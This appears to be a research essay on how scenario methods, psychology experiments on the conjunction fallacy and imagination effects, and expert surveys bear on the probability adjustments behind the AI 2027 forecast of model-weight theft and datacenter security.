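Cross-impact balances, which the German researcher Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, use scores instead of probabilities. Experts choose a few factors, give each a small number of possible states, and score how much each state supports or hinders the states of the other factors, on a scale from −3 to +3. A combination of states is consistent if every factor is in the state that receives the highest total score from the other factors' states, or ties for the highest.

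Take three factors with two states each. The scores below are invented, and the opposite state always gets the same score with the sign reversed:

| State | Effect on fast progress | Effect on heavy government involvement | Effect on strong security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | | +2 | −1 |
| Slow progress | | −2 | 0 |
| Heavy involvement | +1 | | +3 |
| Light involvement | −1 | | −2 |
| Strong security | 0 | 0 | |
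| Weak security | 0 | +1 | |

With fast progress and heavy involvement, strong security scores −1 + 3 = 2 and weak security scores −2, so security has to be strong. The other two factors pass the same check. Of the eight combinations, only this one and its opposite (slow progress, light involvement, weak security) are consistent. The first resembles AI 2027 at the end of 2027, but the method gives no reason to think it more likely than the second.

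Larger studies need far more scores. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) studied Germany's energy transition up to 2050 using 15 factors with three states each, which takes 1,890 scores. They had one language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play all five experts on the panel, and told it to argue and not agree too quickly. The panel gave each score a confidence level. The program then varied the scores at random, changing low-confidence scores more, to see which combinations survived.

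The full transcripts, at more than 250,000 words, let a reader look up the reason for any score, which few human panels allow. But one model plays all five roles, so they share the same training and their opinions are not independent. This is a more extreme version of the problem that Wilson and colleagues tried to model.

Ross and Ross also warn that consistency in this sense "does not guarantee full narrative coherence". The scores compare states but not the events that lead from one to the next, so a writer would still have to invent a believable sequence of events. In the table, for example, heavy government involvement supports strong security even if the government gets involved only a month before the deadline and the work takes five years.

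### Storylines and climate models

Climate and environmental researchers link storylines to numbers with a procedure that Joseph Alcamo named story-and-simulation. A panel of experts and interested parties drafts the storylines. A smaller team translates them into inputs such as population and income growth, and modelling groups calculate results such as emissions. The panel then revises the storylines in light of the results, and the groups rerun the models, until the storylines and results agree. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used a similar process for its emissions scenarios in 2000, in which six modelling teams turned four storylines into 40 scenarios.

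Its authors gave the scenarios no probabilities. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that users would then pick scenarios arbitrarily or treat them all as equally likely. Two of the authors, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, answered that nobody could estimate the likelihood of social developments so far ahead. Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Scenario Culture*, add that a small set of scenarios seldom covers every possible future, which leaves the probabilities "ill-defined".

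The AI 2027 team also moved back and forth between story and research, but Dean worked on both, whereas in the climate procedure different people write the stories and run the models. There, a model result that doesn't fit can force a change in the plot. Even with separate groups, their final agreement isn't evidence that either is right, because they kept revising until they agreed. Ross and Ross note that turning a story into model inputs still depends heavily on the modeller's interpretation.

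### The choice of events

In each of these methods, someone chooses which events to ask about before the calculation begins. Gordon points out that the analysis completely omits any influence missing from the list of events. Duperrin and Godet end their report by warning of the danger of manipulation, since the starting assumptions strongly shape the results. A year later, Duperrin, Godet and Puiseux (1975) applied SMIC to the future of nuclear power in *Les scénarios du développement de l'énergie nucléaire à l'horizon 2000*. They worked for the Atomic Energy Commission, a consultancy and the state electricity company. SMIC can make the answers in such a study obey the rules of probability, but it can't add events that the researchers didn't think of or preferred to leave out.

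The table of invented scores has no entry for attackers, and that one omission can change the result. Fast progress makes better hacking tools likely. If an analyst adds these tools as a fourth factor, with a score of −3 for strong security, then under fast progress and heavy involvement strong security gets −1 + 3 − 3 = −1. In the consistent story, the government now steps in but security stays weak. Both versions of the table follow the rules. Because the scores are on record, a reader who thinks the analyst forgot the attackers can add them and rerun the calculation in a few minutes. Dean's footnotes give the original poll results and a reason for raising them, but no rule that a reader could rerun with a different assumption.

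## Experiments on how stories change probability judgments

Without a fixed rule, the size of an adjustment depends on how likely an event seems to someone who already knows the story. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how stories change that impression. Many participants were students who spent a few minutes on each question, but others were doctors, political experts and professional forecasters.

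### An event with and without its cause

In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul estimated the chances of various events in the following year. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked some of them how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely. Others estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension.

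A suspension has to be at least as likely as an invasion and a suspension together, because it could also happen for other reasons. The forecasters' averages were the wrong way round. The same happened with a question about oil, and with one about a flood that 245 Canadian students answered:

| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Average without the cause | Average with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
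| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

The forecasters' average was more than three times as high when the scenario included the invasion. The inconsistency is probably even larger. Anyone who thought an invasion of Poland would cause half of all possible suspensions should have given a suspension alone a 0.94% chance, nearly seven times the actual average. The absolute numbers are tiny, though, and the answer scale had only nine steps. Since 0.1% and 0.5% were neighbouring steps, adding the invasion moved the average by about one step.

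Tversky and Kahneman think a cause misleads people because it is more natural to judge how likely the effect is once the cause has happened than how likely both are. Suppose an invasion has a 1% chance and would lead to a suspension 20% of the time, so the chance of both is 0.2%. A forecaster who pictures the invasion and thinks of 20% has to divide that by 100, and probably won't lower it enough.

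A question about a man called Mr. F. supports this explanation. In the question, a health survey had picked him at random from the men of British Columbia, and 115 students judged whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second can't be more probable, but 58% of the students chose it. This mistake, judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, is called the conjunction fallacy. Only 29% of another 90 students made it when the age belonged to an unrelated Mr. G., whose age does nothing to explain Mr. F.'s heart attack.

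Some causes raise probability estimates more than others. In one experiment, students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman by how likely they were. Only 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict, but 50% did when the killing was described as a way to stop the employee from talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to raise the estimate if it explains the act well, seems fairly likely itself and isn't something people would think of on their own. The older AI model that notices the theft in AI 2027 probably meets all three conditions for many readers.

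The Polish result can be read more charitably. No forecaster gave contradictory answers, because different people judged the two events. Those who didn't see the version with Poland may not have thought of an invasion, in which case 0.14% was too low and the scenario corrected an oversight. Similarly, if some of the ten respondents in January 2025 never considered that an AI might be monitoring OpenBrain's servers, the story gives Dean a good reason to raise their 46.9%. But oversight can't explain the answers about Mr. F., because the students saw both statements.

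Experts made this mistake too. Tversky and Kahneman had 103 internists rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. One patient was a woman with a blood clot in her lung, which typically causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Most of the doctors ranked the combination of both symptoms as more likely than partial paralysis. Across five such cases, doctors who saw both options on one list made this mistake 91% of the time.

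Training in statistics helped only when the comparison was easy to see. In a well-known question about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student, most people rate "bank teller and active feminist" as more likely than "bank teller". Among undergraduates who rated both statements on a scale, 82% made this mistake, compared with 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. When other statements made the comparison harder to notice, doctoral students in decision science did no better than beginners. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI, concludes in *Burdensome Details* that people who notice the mistake in a direct comparison have corrected only that one case. He worries that futurists' very detailed histories of the future seem far more plausible than they should.

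Raising a polled number to fit a scenario is risky because a convincing causal link can make the conditional probability seem higher than it is, though the adjustment isn't in itself a conjunction fallacy. The experiment about an invasion of Poland can't show whether people overestimated this probability, because nobody knows the true chance that diplomatic relations would have been suspended after an invasion.

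### Imagining and explaining an outcome

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 presidential election, which was soon to take place. Students who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a college football team having a good or a bad season. Imagining a good season made students more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but it didn't change their predictions of the team's record. Carroll also asked some students in both experiments to explain the outcome they had imagined, but explaining it had no additional effect.

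Carroll concludes that an event seems more likely when it is easier to imagine. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found in 1982 that the same is true of events in people's own lives. According to a summary by Sherman, Cialdini, Schwartzman and Reynolds, participants in the 1982 study imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime, and afterwards believed more strongly that the event could happen to them. Sherman and his colleagues also had people imagine catching a disease, and participants thought they were more likely to catch it when its symptoms were easy rather than hard to picture.

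This weakens one argument for writing scenarios, which is that trouble with a plot can reveal a real obstacle. The AI 2027 team had trouble writing a slower good ending, but this may also mean that they know less about diplomacy than about AI research. People who have spent years thinking about AI companies can easily picture a theft of model weights in detail, but they may not find a slow international negotiation as easy to picture. So the difference in how hard the two are to write is only weak evidence about which is more likely.

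Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed the experiments and proposed a broader explanation. To imagine or explain an outcome, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it accounts for what they know. This assumption leads them to look for and interpret evidence in ways that favor that outcome over other possible ones. In Koehler's view, any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true is enough to increase their confidence in it. Writing a scenario and checking whether a number fits one are both such tasks.

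The effect can be large even when the evidence supports no conclusion. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, gave students a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter's answers to a test of how much risk they liked to take. Each firefighter had given two risky and two cautious answers, so the data showed no relationship between risk-taking and success. Students who then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters estimated a correlation of 0.65 on a scale from −1 to 1. Those who explained why risk-takers might make worse ones estimated −0.17, and those who explained nothing estimated 0.32. All three groups were about equally confident, so a forecaster can't tell from their own confidence whether an explanation has changed an estimate.

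### Judging an outcome under a condition

An author who adjusts a polled number has to judge how likely an outcome is if the scenario's assumptions hold. In *Inflation of Conditional Predictions*, Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) tested judgments of this form on questions with known answers. They showed 30 Israeli students pairs of words and asked what percentage of people would give the second word as their first response to the other. Earlier surveys had measured the true percentages, which averaged 9.4%. The students' estimates averaged 49.6%, and every student's average was too high.

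The error was worst for word pairs with a strong link in the wrong direction. "Cod", for example, makes most people think of "fish", but few people who hear "fish" answer "cod". In one experiment, students expected about 64% of people to give such answers, but only 2% did. Koriat and colleagues think the outcome draws attention to whatever in the condition supports it, so someone who has read "cod" thinks of fish as food rather than as pets.

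A scenario's assumptions leave even more room for interpretation than a single word. A forecaster who asks whether fast AI progress will lead to SL5 security thinks of AI systems that find software flaws and officials who have noticed the danger. If the same forecaster asks whether fast progress will let attackers stay ahead, they think of automated hacking and companies too rushed to secure their systems. Both outcomes can seem likely when considered separately. Koriat and colleagues found the same effect with words. Estimates for a word's two most common responses added up to 142.9% when different people judged them, even though each word also had many other responses. When the same people judged both, the totals were still too high, but by less.

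The students were still good at telling common responses from rare ones, and they overestimated only slightly when the two words were unrelated. If the same holds for scenarios, authors may usually judge correctly whether an assumption raises or lowers a probability but misjudge by how much. However, judging word pairs is very different from forecasting geopolitics, and nobody can look up the true percentage for SL5.

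The respondents' answers may have the same bias. Hirt and Markman note that merely giving people an outcome to think about makes it seem more likely. The January poll asked whether the government would find out about a theft, so some of the ten respondents may have thought mainly of ways it could. If so, 46.9% was already too high, and raising it because of a vivid story would add a similar error. A poll could check for this by asking half its respondents instead how likely the theft is to stay secret for a month.

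### Detailed branches and totals above 100%

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, tested scenario exercises on political experts. In the experiments described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), specialists judged the probabilities of broad futures for Canada, such as whether Quebec would secede, and for Japan. They then considered more detailed ways each future could come about. After this, their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%, because each detailed branch seemed plausible enough to deserve a sizable probability.

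The exercises most affected the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many different ideas. Their readiness to see how events could go differently, normally an advantage, led them to give too much probability to too many possibilities. Those he calls hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, found it easier to dismiss possibilities that didn't fit it. Foxes were usually the better forecasters in Tetlock's studies, so a good record doesn't protect a forecaster from this effect.

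Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 47% chance that a theft will be discovered within a month and a 53% chance that it won't. The forecaster then considers where the first clue might come from, and gives 30% to the company's monitoring system, 15% to American spies and 15% to an employee. These add up to 60% for discovery, which together with the 53% for no discovery makes 113%. Rescaling the total to 100% puts discovery at 53%, so it is now the more likely outcome, although the forecaster has learned nothing new.

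No discovery can also be split into branches. If the forecaster gives 30% to a transfer that the thieves successfully disguise, 20% to an alarm that the staff ignore and 20% to a company that keeps the theft quiet, no discovery totals 70%. The two sides now add up to 130%, and scaling them to 100% brings discovery back down to 46%. The order in which the forecaster thinks of the branches shouldn't matter, but listing them for only one side changes the result. A scenario that follows one main line describes only one side in detail, and in AI 2027 that side is discovery.

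### Scenarios given to people who adjust forecasts

Companies often have a model predict demand for a product and then let a manager change the forecast. Dilek Önkal, Paul Goodwin and their colleagues have studied how scenarios affect such judgments, so their experiments are the closest to Dean's adjustments. In *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, Önkal, Sayım and Gönül (2013) gave people past data and a model's forecast, with a best-case scenario, a worst-case scenario, both or neither. Those who received scenarios changed the forecast less.

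The scenarios in the experiment may have made the model's forecast easier to accept, because both were part of the same advice. In AI 2027, the story gave Dean a reason to depart from the poll. This difference may explain why the experiment's result seems to contradict the worry that stories lead people to depart from the numbers.

The scenarios also made people more confident, according to *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019). Their own experiment left out the model's forecast. They showed 68 business students in Turkey 20 weeks of weekly demand for six phones and tablets and asked them to forecast the next week. Some students saw only the data. Others also read two short scenarios for each product, for example a hopeful one about its reputation or the economy and a gloomy one about a dispute with a supplier. The data were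 random numbers around an average of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125.

| Information | Average distance from 125 |
|---|---|
| Data only | 16.9 units |
| Data and two mildly worded scenarios | 24.3 units |
| Data and two strongly worded scenarios | 23.4 units |
| Data only, commercial forecasting software | 10.7 units |

Students who read the scenarios were much less accurate, even though the two scenarios in each pair pointed in opposite directions. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that students paid attention to the scenario that matched the latest figure and discounted the other. By their statistical model, if demand in the last week was 20 units above average, students without scenarios raised their forecasts by about 21 units and students with scenarios by about 30. The right response was to ignore the latest figure. Even so, the students who read the scenarios rated them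 above 4 out of 5 for usefulness.

The scenarios were also meant to remind students how widely demand could vary, but this didn't work. Nearly all the students in every group, with or without scenarios, were overconfident and behaved as if demand varied far less than it did.

The stories in the experiment were invented and unrelated to the random numbers, so paying attention to them could only make a forecast worse. A real scenario may contain true information, such as the fact that a supplier is close to bankruptcy, and people who use it could then forecast better than those who see only the data. The results therefore don't show that scenarios are harmful in general, but they do show that people find worthless stories helpful and that two opposite stories don't necessarily cancel out. People who forecast AI progress may make the same mistake. After an impressive new model is released, a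 scenario of fast progress fits the latest news, and a slow one read alongside it may have little influence.

In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019) had people make forecasts based on a given scenario, and some of them also had an opposite scenario available. Seeing the opposite scenario made people more confident and pushed their forecasts further in the direction of the original one. For example, an optimistic scenario led to an even higher forecast when people could compare it with a pessimistic one. Experts who are asked for numbers within each of several published, contrasting scenarios may therefore exaggerate the differences because they see the scenarios side by side.

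The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In an older study that Goodwin and colleagues cite, optimistic, pessimistic and middle-ground scenarios made forecasters more confident but not more accurate. In their own experiment, scenarios reduced accuracy and left overconfidence unchanged. Önkal and colleagues' participants stayed closer to the model, which helps when the model is good but hurts when it omits something. These experiments give little reason to expect a story to improve a number, unless the story contains relevant facts that the number leaves out.

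### Noise, wording and frequencies

Some psychologists doubt that the conjunction fallacy reveals anything special about stories. In 2014, Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed that people estimate probabilities correctly in principle but with random errors. In their model, a person recalls examples and counts how many fit the event, but misreads each one with a small probability d. If the true probability is p, the average estimate is

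(1 − 2d) × p + d

With d = 10%, an event with a 2% chance gets an average estimate of about 12%, an event with a 90% chance gets 82%, and 50% stays at 50%. Individual estimates vary randomly around these averages, so when two events together are almost as likely as one of them alone, the pair will often get a higher estimate than the single event.

Costello and Watts tested the model with a combination of four estimates in which these errors should cancel out:

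P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

By the rules of probability, this is zero. People's judgments about everyday events, such as types of weather, gave an average close to zero, although many of the same people committed the conjunction fallacy. A general tendency to overestimate the probability of combined events wouldn't produce this pattern.

The model can explain part of the result for Mr. F. Most men who have had a heart attack are over 55, so "heart attack and over 55" is nearly as likely as "heart attack", and small errors can easily reverse the two. Mr. G., an unrelated man, is much less likely to be over 55, so the gap is wider and fewer people should get the order wrong. But random errors of equal size can't make more than half of people choose the less likely option, and 58% did for Mr. F. Costello and Watts therefore also assume that judgments about combinations contain more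 error than judgments about single events. To produce the 82% for Linda, the model must include a lot of this extra error, and resemblance to a stereotype seems a more natural explanation.

Which account is right affects whether an author can improve the adjustments by averaging several people's estimates. Random errors would push some numbers toward the plot and others away from it, so averaging would remove much of the scatter. If the story causes the error, everyone who knows the story will tend to err in the same direction, and averaging won't help.

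Other critics blame the wording of the questions. In ordinary speech, "probable" can mean plausible or well supported, and a feminist bank teller is a more plausible picture of Linda than a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman ruled out several such misunderstandings. In one version, they asked students which statement about Linda they would bet $10 on, with no mention of probability. Fewer students chose "feminist bank teller" than before, but 56% still did.

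For the health survey, a change of wording made far more difference:

| What students estimated | Share who put "heart attack and over 55" above "heart attack" |
|---|---|
| Percentages for both | 65% |
| The same, after the percentage of men over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers of men out of 100 | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100, after the number of men over 55 | 11% |

Tversky and Kahneman think that counting individual men makes it obvious that one group is part of the other. Another explanation is that a count is less ambiguous than a probability. Either way, polls could ask for counts. Experts could imagine 100 versions of 2027 in which a state steals a leading model, and say how many have AI progress as fast as in the story. They could then say in how many of the fast versions, and in how many of the others, the government finds out within a month. Their answers would also give the two conditional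 probabilities that Dean lacked. Counting wouldn't remove every bias, since students who answered in counts still made mistakes, and nobody has a record of 100 thefts to count from.

### Explaining an alternative

Hirt and Markman's experiments offer a remedy that scenario authors could easily try. In the early summer of 1993, they recruited 115 people who considered themselves knowledgeable about baseball. The volunteers read about the seven teams in one division, and most then wrote down what might explain a first-place finish by the Montreal Expos. Some went on to explain a first-place finish by another team. Everyone then estimated Montreal's chance of finishing first:

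| Explanations written | Average chance for Montreal |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Montreal | 69% |
| Montreal, then St. Louis | 45% |
| Montreal, then Chicago | 51% |
| Montreal, then a team of their choice | 45% |
| Montreal, then Florida | 64% |

A few minutes of writing raised probability judgments by 23 points, and a few more minutes of writing removed nearly all of that increase. The increase was not removed in the same way when the alternative was Florida, a new team that hardly anyone expected to win. An author may therefore gain little from comparing a plot only with a far-fetched alternative.

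In an experiment with 548 students and a fictional football game, explaining both a narrow and a convincing win by the same team also removed the bias, so the second explanation didn't have to be the opposite of the first. Hirt and Markman think the second task makes people realise that the result is less predictable than it seemed, so they start to consider other possibilities on their own.

The two endings of AI 2027 don't provide this protection, because the White House learns of the theft before the story splits. AI 2027 would have needed a version that explains how the theft stays secret.

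The remedy only returns people to their starting estimates, which may not be accurate. Volunteers who explained nothing gave Montreal a 46% chance in a seven-team division, although on average they ranked Philadelphia slightly higher. If they thought Philadelphia had at least the same chance, no more than 8% was left for the other five teams, four of which they considered fairly plausible contenders.

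Koriat and colleagues had less success with alternatives. In one experiment, 20 students saw a word pair and named two other possible responses before estimating how common the given response was. For pairs with a strong link in the wrong direction, they predicted 56%, compared with about 64% for students who named no alternatives. The true figure was 2%. The researchers suspect that the given word influenced which alternatives came to mind. Naming another word also takes much less thought than explaining how another team could win. An author who knows a plot well may think only of close variations on it, so it would be safer to have someone who hasn't read it write the alternative.

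### Authors who work on a story for months

None of these experiments followed people who built a scenario over months. The baseball volunteers read for 15 minutes before writing, and the business students received scenarios that someone else had written. The experiments also didn't have participants adjust an expert poll's average to fit a story of their own.

Working on a story for longer could make the effect stronger. Kokotajlo and his co-authors revised their plot many times, and each time they had to assume for a while that it was true. The effect can also last. In one study that Hirt and Markman review, people were still more confident in a theory a week after explaining it. Unlike the students, an author also has reasons to want the story to hold up.

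Months of work also give authors time to learn more and hear objections. In the baseball experiment, the more people knew about the sport, the less a written explanation raised their estimate for Montreal. The AI 2027 team threw away whole drafts, so they had also explained other outcomes. But the doctors who misjudged symptoms were experts too, and they had far more experience with patients than anyone has with superhuman AI.

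While Kokotajlo and Lifland worked on the story, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved away from the plot's date and Lifland's moved toward it. Real AI systems improved quickly during that time, which could explain Lifland's change without any influence from the story. No comparable forecasters spent the same months writing a slow scenario, so we can't tell whether writing the story affected either forecast.

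Even a weak effect would matter for the numbers that Dean raised. An effect one-seventh as large as the one for Montreal would make detection of the theft more likely than not.

The experiments apply more directly to readers than to authors. Someone who reads AI 2027 in an evening is given a vivid chain of causes chosen by someone else, much as the participants were, and has little time to work out an alternative. The same applies to any expert who reads the story before giving the authors a probability.

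## Surveys that ask experts for forecasts under a stated scenario

A pollster can write the scenario's assumptions into the question and let the experts judge how much those assumptions matter, instead of adjusting the poll result afterwards. If the pollster also asks for an overall forecast and the scenario's probability, readers get the probabilities that the workshop polls behind AI 2027 did not collect.

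### Economic forecasts with and without rapid AI progress

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used this design to study the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents gave an overall forecast for each economic measure, then a forecast under each of three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030:

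- In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days and can write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.

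An ability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The researchers told respondents that the scenarios covered abilities and not adoption, which regulation or social norms could delay. Respondents therefore had to forecast how quickly businesses would adopt the technology.

The table gives each group's median forecasts for annual GDP growth. "AI experts" are the company staff and policy researchers together.

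| Group | Respondents | Average chance of rapid scenario | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 52 | 16.1% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 12.6% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 401 | 18.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

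Karger and colleagues summarize the forecasts as 2.5% growth overall and around 4% for experts under rapid progress. The 4% applies to the middle of the century. For 2025–2029, the rapid-progress scenario raises economists' forecasts by only 0.8 percentage points and AI experts' by 1.2. A small effect is plausible for those years because they end before the scenario's deadline.

The economists' answers to other questions moved by very different amounts:

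| Economists' median forecast for 2030 | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Share of adults in the labor force | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Share of US electricity used by AI | 4.0% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Share of work hours assisted by generative AI | 10.1% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| Average life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

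Rapid progress more than doubles the forecast for assisted work hours but barely changes the one for life satisfaction. The further an outcome is from the technology, the more other factors can weaken the technology's effect on it. The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. SL5 security could resemble either kind of outcome, because AI might speed up the work directly, but construction, staff vetting and government decisions could still limit how fast it goes.

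### How large the shift is as a probability

Dean adjusted probabilities, not growth rates. The economists also gave 10th and 90th percentiles, and Karger and colleagues used these to build a combined distribution for growth in 2025–2029, which allows a rough conversion:

| Event | Chance overall | Chance under rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Growth above 2.3% | About 55% | 75% |
| Growth above 3.4% | 25% | About 49% |

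Economists raised these probabilities by 20 to 24 points when told to assume rapid progress. Dean had to add only 3.1 points to make discovery of the theft more likely than not, and 8.5 points to raise the probability of SL5 before 2028 to 50%. Both increases would be easy to defend if fast progress affected security as much as it affects growth.

But that assumption has little support. Nearly everyone expects better AI to raise output, but it could help attackers as much as defenders. The economists also gave rapid progress only a 14% chance. Security professionals at an AI safety workshop may have thought it much more likely, in which case their forecasts would already include more of its effect and there would be less to add.

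The economists' answers do fit together. Weighting their three scenario forecasts for growth by the average probabilities gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

which matches their overall forecast. Medians don't have to average out exactly, so this is only a rough check. It is also a weak check on the rapid forecast. If the economists had exaggerated the effect of rapid progress by a full point, the total would change by just 0.14.

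Some of the consistency arose because the survey team contacted respondents with conflicting answers and let them revise. When the researchers later fitted full distributions, they still could not reconcile the overall and rapid forecasts of 11–21% of economists, depending on the question and year. The fitting method may have caused some of these failures. But if people who spend a working day on a survey have this much trouble, ten people on a video call would probably also need help making their forecasts consistent.

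### Disagreement within a scenario

Experts in this survey disagreed almost as much when they all assumed the same pace of AI progress. Karger and colleagues divided the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 by source. About 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1% from disagreement about growth within the same scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how likely the scenarios were.

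The forecasts were also less certain under the rapid scenario, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points for the combined distribution, compared with 1.5 overall. Economists have plenty of data on economies growing at 2.5% but none on an economy where machines outperform people at most tasks.

Security experts might be similar. If so, asking them to assume AI 2027's pace would have moved the average without narrowing the spread, and ten respondents would have been no more adequate than before.

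### The scenario question in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

To combine forecasts made under different scenarios, a reader needs the probability of each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the economic survey, first asked about similar scenarios in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys. In November 2025 it announced that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress.

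Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that the survey asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for actual progress, not how probable each scenario was. Bouchard compared this to asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. That share will be close to 0% or 100%, so someone who thinks an eruption slightly more likely than not could reasonably answer 100%.

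A respondent could also answer with an average over the possible futures. Let p be the probability of rapid progress, a the share of panelists who would recognize it if it happened, and b the share who would choose "rapid" even if it didn't. The expected share is then

p × a + (1 − p) × b

An answer of 23% can therefore come from people with very different beliefs about AI. The last column shows the consequences for a forecaster who accepts the 41.5% poll result for SL5 and thinks rapid progress would raise it to 80%:

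| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it otherwise | Probability of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% | Chance of SL5 without rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% | 30% |
| 80% | 15% | 12% | 36% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% | 18% |

The SL5 column is only an illustration, because LEAP's rapid scenario has a deadline in 2030 and AI 2027's pace is much faster. But it shows that anyone who used the 23% as a probability could be far off about the scenario and about everything they calculated from it. Some respondents may also have misread the question and given their own probability instead, so no formula can recover the right number from the published average.

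The Forecasting Research Institute had corrected the report by 2 December 2025. It now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. A comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* notes the same correction there. Bouchard credits titotal, who criticized AI 2027's timelines model, with persuading the institute to make the change.

A coauthor of the report defended asking about the panel's future opinion on the grounds that nobody can settle objectively which scenario came true, but the institute can count the panelists' choices and reward accurate forecasts. That is a good reason to ask about a panel, but it doesn't require asking about vote shares. A pollster can instead ask for the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice.

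Karger and colleagues came closer to this by asking for the chance that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match. Even that is not quite the probability of the scenario. If a respondent thinks the panel has a 5% chance of getting it wrong either way, an answer of 14% corresponds to a 10% chance of rapid progress:

(0.14 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.10

A scenario can also be the "best match" for a future that doesn't fit its whole description. If AI stops improving altogether, that still counts as slow progress, and a future that falls a little short of the rapid description can count as rapid. A scenario author whose plot needs every item in the description should use a lower probability than the survey reports.

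### Cybercrime and government restrictions

LEAP's later surveys have covered subjects such as robotics, security and geopolitics, and AI timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarizes the ninth survey, which ran in May and June 2026 and had two questions close to the subject of Dean's forecast.

The first was about losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert's forecasts were:

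| Year | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | 24% |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | 43% |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 52% |

Experts who predicted high losses argued that AI favors attackers, because old systems and human habits are hard to defend. This gives a reason to question Dean's adjustments, which raised the chance of good security because AI progress was fast. However, many respondents expected the losses to come from deepfakes and personalized messages, which threaten ordinary people more than a guarded datacenter with a large government budget. Losses can also rise while security improves, if criminals attempt far more attacks.

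The forecasts for 2026 are odd because the year was almost half over when the experts answered, yet they expected 24% higher losses in that year if AI turned out to have advanced rapidly by 2030. They may have reasoned that rapid progress by 2030 would probably already be under way in 2026. Seeing the scenarios together may also have led them to exaggerate the contrast, as it did for participants in earlier experiments with paired scenarios.

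The second question was about government involvement. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models. The institute gives no separate figures for slow and rapid progress on this question, so the answers can't show how much more governments would get involved if AI progressed faster, which is what Dean's argument depends on.

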